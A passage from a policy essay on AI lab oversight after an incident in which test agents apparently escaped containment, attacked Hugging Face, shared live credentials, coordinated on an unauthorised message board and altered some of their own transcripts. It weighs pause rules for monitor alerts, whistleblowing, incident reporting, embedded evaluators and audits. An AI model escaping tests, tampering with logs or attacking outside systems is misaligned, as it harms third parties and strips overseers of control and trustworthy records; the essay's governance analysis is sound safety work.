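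The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Korbak says that communicating with METR was his job, and that he was told only verbally that the problem was how he had done it. Balesni had been urging AI companies not to adopt designs that would hide a model's reasoning from people. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss this proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from it first. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

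Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what information it thinks the three researchers mishandled. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that there may be legal and ethical reasons for OpenAI's silence, but notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Some remember Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024 for an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

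There is also evidence that OpenAI tolerated criticism. On 11 September, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Still, a company may tolerate critical posts but be much less tolerant of employees who talk to outside investigators.

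SB 53 would probably not have protected the conversations with Greenblatt, because it covers reports to the government and within the company, but not to research groups. The three researchers' internal warnings about new model designs might qualify if they described a specific and substantial danger. If the researchers could show that such a warning contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule would help them only after they had lost their jobs and gone to court.

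A clear rule about what employees can tell evaluators would have helped earlier. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures. OpenAI's researchers asked for similar clarity in a letter to the company's leaders. Such a rule might not have saved their jobs, since OpenAI suspected a leak of the kind of information that Anthropic excludes, but it would have given everyone the same standard for judging what they had done.

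OpenAI could also have given written reasons and let its board's Safety and Security Committee review the evidence before the dismissals took effect. The committee could have examined trade secrets without publishing them, and staff would have known that someone other than the researchers' managers had checked the evidence.

Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. He is a party to the dispute, but his claim is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing him, because employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure how to avoid doing the same.

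### What public resignations can show

Public resignations show that some well-informed people thought they could achieve more outside the company. They don't prove that internal channels have failed, as critics often claim, because people leave for many reasons, which even former colleagues may not know. Fortune (2024) reported that when several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, Kokotajlo suspected that they shared his worries but could not speak for all of them.

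The number of resignations also depends on how many employees are worried. Suppose 1,000 employees have serious concerns, and 1% of them resign publicly when channels work well and 2% when channels work badly. That makes 10 resignations with good channels and 20 with bad ones. But if a new danger doubles the number of worried employees to 2,000, there will be 20 resignations even with good channels. The number of worried employees may well have risen in this way in 2026. Wang estimated that the nearly 1,400 people who signed a petition to slow AI development made up about 8–10% of the leading companies' staff.

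A lack of resignations also does not show that channels for dissent work. Under OpenAI's old exit agreements, a departing employee could lose a great deal of money by criticising the company.

A resignation is better evidence when the person describes a specific concern, who received it and how they replied, and when others can check the account. David Robinson's essay was mainly about OpenAI's culture and its lack of experts from other industries. A better hotline would not have supplied those experts. The account of the warning about monitoring is more useful evidence because it includes the executives' reply, although the public has it only second-hand.

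### Pausing when nobody is sure

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced a rule for severe alerts from the automated monitors that examine its agents' reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

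People have to carry out this pause, though some press coverage described it as automatic. When OpenAI announced the rule in August, it was still building a system to shut down tests if nobody responded.

Ordinary stop-work authority depends on someone being willing to interrupt colleagues who want to continue. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the hacking test didn't need to stop, and anyone who disagreed would have had to argue with them. Under the new rule, the staff would have had to prove that the alert was false, which they could not have done because agents were using an unauthorised message board and moving around the network.

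But the rule would have applied only if OpenAI had treated the June alert as severe, and in August the company was still deciding which signals should trigger an escalation. The research team also helps decide whether an alert is false, so people who want their results can influence the decision. And a pause achieves little if they can simply restart the test, as OpenAI did on 7 July. The company has promised to specify who can approve a restart, and that person should not be responsible for the test or its deadline.

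An hour can also be too long. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, and 29 minutes later agents were sharing the company's live credentials. The rule would have worked only if the monitors had raised the alarm earlier. Constantin reports that when OpenAI replayed the incident, the monitors raised it more than 30 hours earlier.

False alarms need not cost much computing time. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and training jobs a week, each lasting a day, and one of them involves a serious escape. If monitors wrongly flag 0.5% of the harmless jobs, staff will receive about 50 false alarms a week. If they settle 90% of these within half an hour, five will lead to a pause. With pauses of four hours, the cost would be:

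| What each pause stops | Working time lost |
|---|---|
| Only the job that raised the alarm | Less than 0.01% |
| Everything the company runs | About 12% |

A developer therefore needs to be able to stop one suspicious job without stopping everything else, and OpenAI says it is building tools for this. The pause has to cover more jobs when agents in different jobs can communicate, as they did before the Hugging Face break-in.

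The greater harm may be that responders become less attentive. In this example they would answer about seven false alarms a day, and might start to assume that the next alarm was false too. That would be normalisation of deviance, which the team is supposed to prevent. OpenAI plans automated tests of whether its security controls work. It could also test its responders by staging realistic escapes without warning and counting how often they pause the job in time.

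### Sharing reports between companies

In aviation, a pilot's confidential report can warn crews at every other airline. AI developers could benefit in the same way, since agents escaped from tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But so many people file reports in aviation that a reader can rarely guess who wrote an anonymous one. Only a few companies train frontier models, and perhaps a dozen people know about a particular test, so a manager might be able to tell who wrote a useful report even without a name on it.

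Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle to sharing incident reports than they seem. Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes model architectures, but another developer rarely needs to know a model's architecture to learn how the model escaped. OpenAI's agents got out through Artifactory, a program that other companies also use to distribute software. OpenAI could report the vulnerability, the kind of task that led agents to look for it, and how long staff took to notice, without explaining how it built the model.

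Companies may worry more about lawsuits. Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. California's attorney general sued the company in November, after the Hugging Face break-in. Lawyers could use a frank report as evidence in cases like these. As in aviation, a reporting system for AI would need to protect people who report, with exceptions for crimes and serious harm.

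SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary national system (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would make incident reports compulsory. It would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A voluntary system could gather more candid accounts of near misses, but companies could leave out the most embarrassing ones. It would make sense to require reports of serious incidents and protect voluntary reports of everything else.

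### Which mechanisms are worth adopting

The pause rule is the most promising of these mechanisms for AI developers. Developers can stop a computer job far more easily than an airline can stop a flight, and if the job pauses by default, nobody needs the courage to call for a stop. The rule still needs to define a severe alert clearly and have someone independent decide on restarting. Staff should also keep an individual right to stop work, because monitors will miss some dangers that people notice.

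Formal dissent should transfer well too, because it does not depend on the technology. OpenAI already has a board committee that can delay a release. If employees could appeal to it, and the release had to wait for its answer, their objections would reach people who aren't responsible for meeting the release schedule. Objections to a running test would need an answer within hours, so the committee would have to give someone else the authority to respond.

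Whistleblower protection is mainly useful as a last resort. It can deter retaliation and help information reach a regulator, but it works slowly and does little to settle technical disagreements. It should also cover contractors and authorised conversations with outside evaluators.

Confidential reporting by individuals will probably work less well than in aviation until there are many more AI companies or until employees trust whoever receives the reports. Incident reports from companies are more practical because they don't depend on hiding an employee's identity.

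## Whether independent review transfers to AI developers

A board committee that hears an employee's appeal needs to check what executives tell it. Independent reviewers can do this if their pay, budget, information and methods do not depend on the people they review. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began arranging for outside evaluators to work in their offices, but the companies chose the evaluators and decided how much the evaluators could see.

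### Internal auditors and safety cases

Many banks have "three lines of defence" against risk. The staff who take risks manage them day to day, a separate risk department sets and monitors limits, and internal auditors check the work of both and report to the board. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, has proposed that AI developers adopt this model. At OpenAI, such auditors could have sampled the security alerts of May and June 2026 and asked why nobody had connected them.

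Internal auditors would have good access to information, because a company will show its own employees messages and training methods that it would hide from outsiders. The board could protect their budget. Their pay is a bigger problem, since employees of AI companies often own shares, and an auditor who delays a valuable model could lose a lot of money. Paying auditors in cash and letting a board committee appoint them would help, but they would still be employees of the company, which could bias them even if they held no shares.

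Auditors normally report on decisions but don't make them, so someone else needs the power to refuse. Safety cases also need someone with that power. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a developer continues frontier training. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to keep training and cover models that nobody plans to release, like the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

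But a safety case offers little protection if the person who judges it also wants the training to continue. Under OpenAI's present chain of command, Sam Altman would decide whether to accept it, unless the board overruled him. The board's Safety and Security Committee would be more independent, but a training run raises new questions every week, and a small committee of outsiders could not answer them all. The committee could appoint a full-time official to accept or reject each case. Barkett and colleagues want a similar safety organisation, with the power to delay a model even when managers are under pressure to release it and cannot override the delay.

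### What the Hugging Face investigators could examine

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the break-in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Donors fund METR, so OpenAI did not control the investigators' salaries.

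OpenAI did control the scope. It set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. It excluded the earlier incidents during training, the compromise of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. An employee saw the message board in May, but that was before the period under review. The alert of 27 June fell within the period, but the investigators asked what the agents did and why. Their report explains in detail why agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI's staff let the test run.

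Within that scope, OpenAI gave the investigators more access than it had first planned. It had scheduled a single two-day visit, but after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

Unlike submarine inspectors, the investigators also had to review agents that had researched how to alter their own transcripts. The agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked. The changes were small, but reviewers of AI agents clearly need logs that the agents cannot access. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to use AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", for much of the analysis. If some of these were OpenAI's own models, the review was less independent than it looked.

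An unpaid reviewer can still depend on a company for access. METR's investigators wrote that they knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. METR also disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot with several companies, that it had offered participants a "silent exit option", set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Dropping weak claims is good practice, but METR might have tried harder to strengthen some of them if it had not needed the companies' cooperation.

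METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Investigators would also need to examine the staff's role. Barkett and colleagues point to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. A similar board could have started its investigation with the May sighting, even without OpenAI's consent.

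### Evaluators at work inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the main terms and reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

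OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the four organisations published their conditions, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Team | Size or length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
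| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Nothing about internal-only models, and OpenAI may redact other non-public information |

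METR's position at Anthropic is the most independent of the three. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, and its team can look around much as an employee would. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Transluce is also unpaid, and it wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access during its work and will report which requests OpenAI refused. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, is a weaker check because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's arrangement looked like contract work. He welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but concluded that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise.

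Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the four teams seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it and is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

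The list of staff whom evaluators may talk to freely matters because, before the Hugging Face break-in, the warnings were scattered among a few people. Suppose ten of a company's 3,000 technical staff know about a troubling alert, and the list has 60 names. If the company drew it up without regard to the alert, the chance of including at least one of the ten would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 600 names, the chance would be 89%. A sensible company would improve these odds by choosing the staff who seem most relevant, but neither the company nor the evaluators can know in advance who will be.

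Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI has a fair reason to want this, since employees' casual remarks may be wrong. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

In July, Transluce's terms would have prevented it from publishing its results on the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that model was internal-only. However, Transluce will give the board's Safety and Security Committee an unredacted report and can raise concerns with the committee directly, so the committee will not have to rely only on the executives it oversees for information.

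### Findings that readers cannot check

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that they might dangerously speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company judges this kind of question less reliably when it reviews its own work, because it doesn't have to act if it concludes that the threshold hasn't been crossed.

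On the same day, METR published a longer study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

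Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He said that this study began before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

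His argument is reasonable for training methods, though it would be much weaker for an account of how staff handled an alert. But Anthropic decides which details are dangerous to publish, and it has a commercial interest in keeping them secret. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without anyone publishing the evidence.

### What laws and the White House accord require

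Anthropic and OpenAI could end these arrangements, or make the next round narrower. A legal duty would be harder to escape.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An annual audit might miss a problem like the one at OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face came 46 days after the first sighting of the message board, so an audit starting on a random day of the year would have about a 13% chance of starting in that period. Auditors could have found weaknesses in the test environment or in the handling of alerts long before May, but only if they examined internal testing as well as released products. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, that law could replace the Illinois one before the first audit.

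California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and to regularly send summaries to the state's emergency services office, but the developers do the assessments themselves. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

Two other California bills would build up the auditing profession without requiring developers to use it. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. This protection would give developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow conflict-of-interest rules.

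The European Union has the strongest powers over models on the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict or withdraw it. But the AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market and largely leaves out those used purely for internal purposes. A research prototype in a test environment in California would probably be beyond the Commission's reach until the company released it.

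In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, leading developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its new assessments support that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz found this plausible, even though the assessments fell short of what Altman had promised. If a six-week study of selected tests counts towards the accord, the accord requires little.

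### Does the expertise exist outside?

Auditors have to understand frontier models, whether a developer hires them or the law requires the audit. Barkett and colleagues argue that people gain this expertise by building the models, so it accumulates inside the developers and outsiders fall further behind every year. Outside reviewers may then rely more and more on the developer's tests and explanations, until they are independent in name only. The FAA came to depend on Boeing's employees in much the same way before the 737 MAX crashes.

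OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce already has some similarities to Boeing's arrangement with the people who checked its aircraft. OpenAI approves the staff that Transluce sends, and Transluce will mostly examine tests that OpenAI designed. But OpenAI may screen those staff only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and unlike Boeing, it does not set the reviewers' salaries. Transluce can also use some of its own tools. METR has more freedom to choose its methods at OpenAI, where it will study the company's largest reinforcement-learning run and set its own priorities within it.

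So far, lack of access has been a bigger obstacle than lack of expertise. Three outsiders reconstructed the aims of hundreds of agents after six days on site, and METR knew enough about Anthropic's models to question the company's judgement on a threshold. But these reviewers are a few very skilled people. Barkett and colleagues may turn out to be right if the law requires regular audits of every large developer and there are too few such people to do them.

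Government institutes could employ more of the testers. Those at Britain's AI Security Institute do not depend on a developer for their pay or budget. They would still need a legal right of access, because an institute that tests models by invitation depends, like METR, on the companies' goodwill. Governments also struggle to match the salaries that AI developers offer.

Pooled funding would address a different weakness, which is auditors' dependence on a few clients. If six developers each hire their own auditor and one auditor works for two of them, a single unhappy client can take away half its income. An accountant with hundreds of clients is under much less pressure. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors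 less dependent on the companies they audit. It also calls for waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and for a public body that can strip bad auditors of their accreditation.

Their main proposal is a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" for describing how far readers can trust an audit. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and examine the whole company, including its internal use of models. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

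The scale would make drift towards delegation easier to see, because an auditor who accepted more and more of the company's own evidence would have to report a lower level. It would not create any experts, however. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when its assumptions stop being true, and a serious incident to trigger a new review. Under such a rule, the compromise of OpenAI's server on 5 July could have triggered a review before the annual audit. Their proposals call for some caution because several of the co-authors work for organisations that would supply the audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce.

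### Peer review among rivals

AI developers have enough experts to review each other, as American nuclear companies do through INPO. They also have the same motive as those companies, because one company's failure can hurt the rest. Every leading developer faced more suspicion after one company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Nuclear companies had less to hide from each other than AI developers do, because most of them sold electricity in separate territories. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep it from other developers, and it would be very unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers spend two weeks reading its training records.

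A narrower kind of peer review could work, in which developers inspect how others isolate their test environments, protect their logs and respond to alerts. Inspectors wouldn't need to know how a model was trained. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluating its systems. Hugging Face does not compete directly to train the most capable models, and its staff have unusual first-hand knowledge of what escaped agents can do.

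The lack of an insurer and a regulator is a harder problem. INPO can rely on both to back up its ratings, but an AI developer that ignored its peers would currently suffer little more than embarrassment. Insurers might eventually charge more for poor containment, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle which AI risks insurers cover. They also suggest that governments make audits a condition of buying AI systems, which would penalize developers for bad reviews sooner than a new regulator could.

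### Which arrangements are worth having

Internal audit is worth adopting now, because it is cheap and the auditors can read almost everything. It should supplement outside review, since outsiders have little reason to trust a company's assessment of itself. Safety cases for training are a good idea only if someone outside the research hierarchy can reject them. Otherwise they are likely to become mere paperwork, like the safety case that failed on the Nimrod aircraft.

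Embedded evaluation is the most useful voluntary arrangement, and METR's terms at Anthropic are the best so far. OpenAI's pilots would be much stronger if every team could read internal messages, speak privately to any employee, and publish safety findings about internal-only models. For serious incidents, an invited team is a poor substitute for investigators with a legal right to choose their own dates and questions.

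Mandatory audits would last longer than any pledge, but they need to cover developers' internal use of their models and begin promptly after an incident. The White House accord is too vague to rely on. Peer review could improve containment, though a company probably wouldn't act on unwelcome advice unless a regulator backed it.

None of the evaluators working inside Anthropic or OpenAI can stop a training run or a release. At OpenAI, the board's committee can delay a release and will soon receive Transluce's unredacted findings. If the committee also had to approve restarting any test or training run after a serious escape, and heard from the evaluators before deciding, people with independent information could influence someone with the power to refuse.
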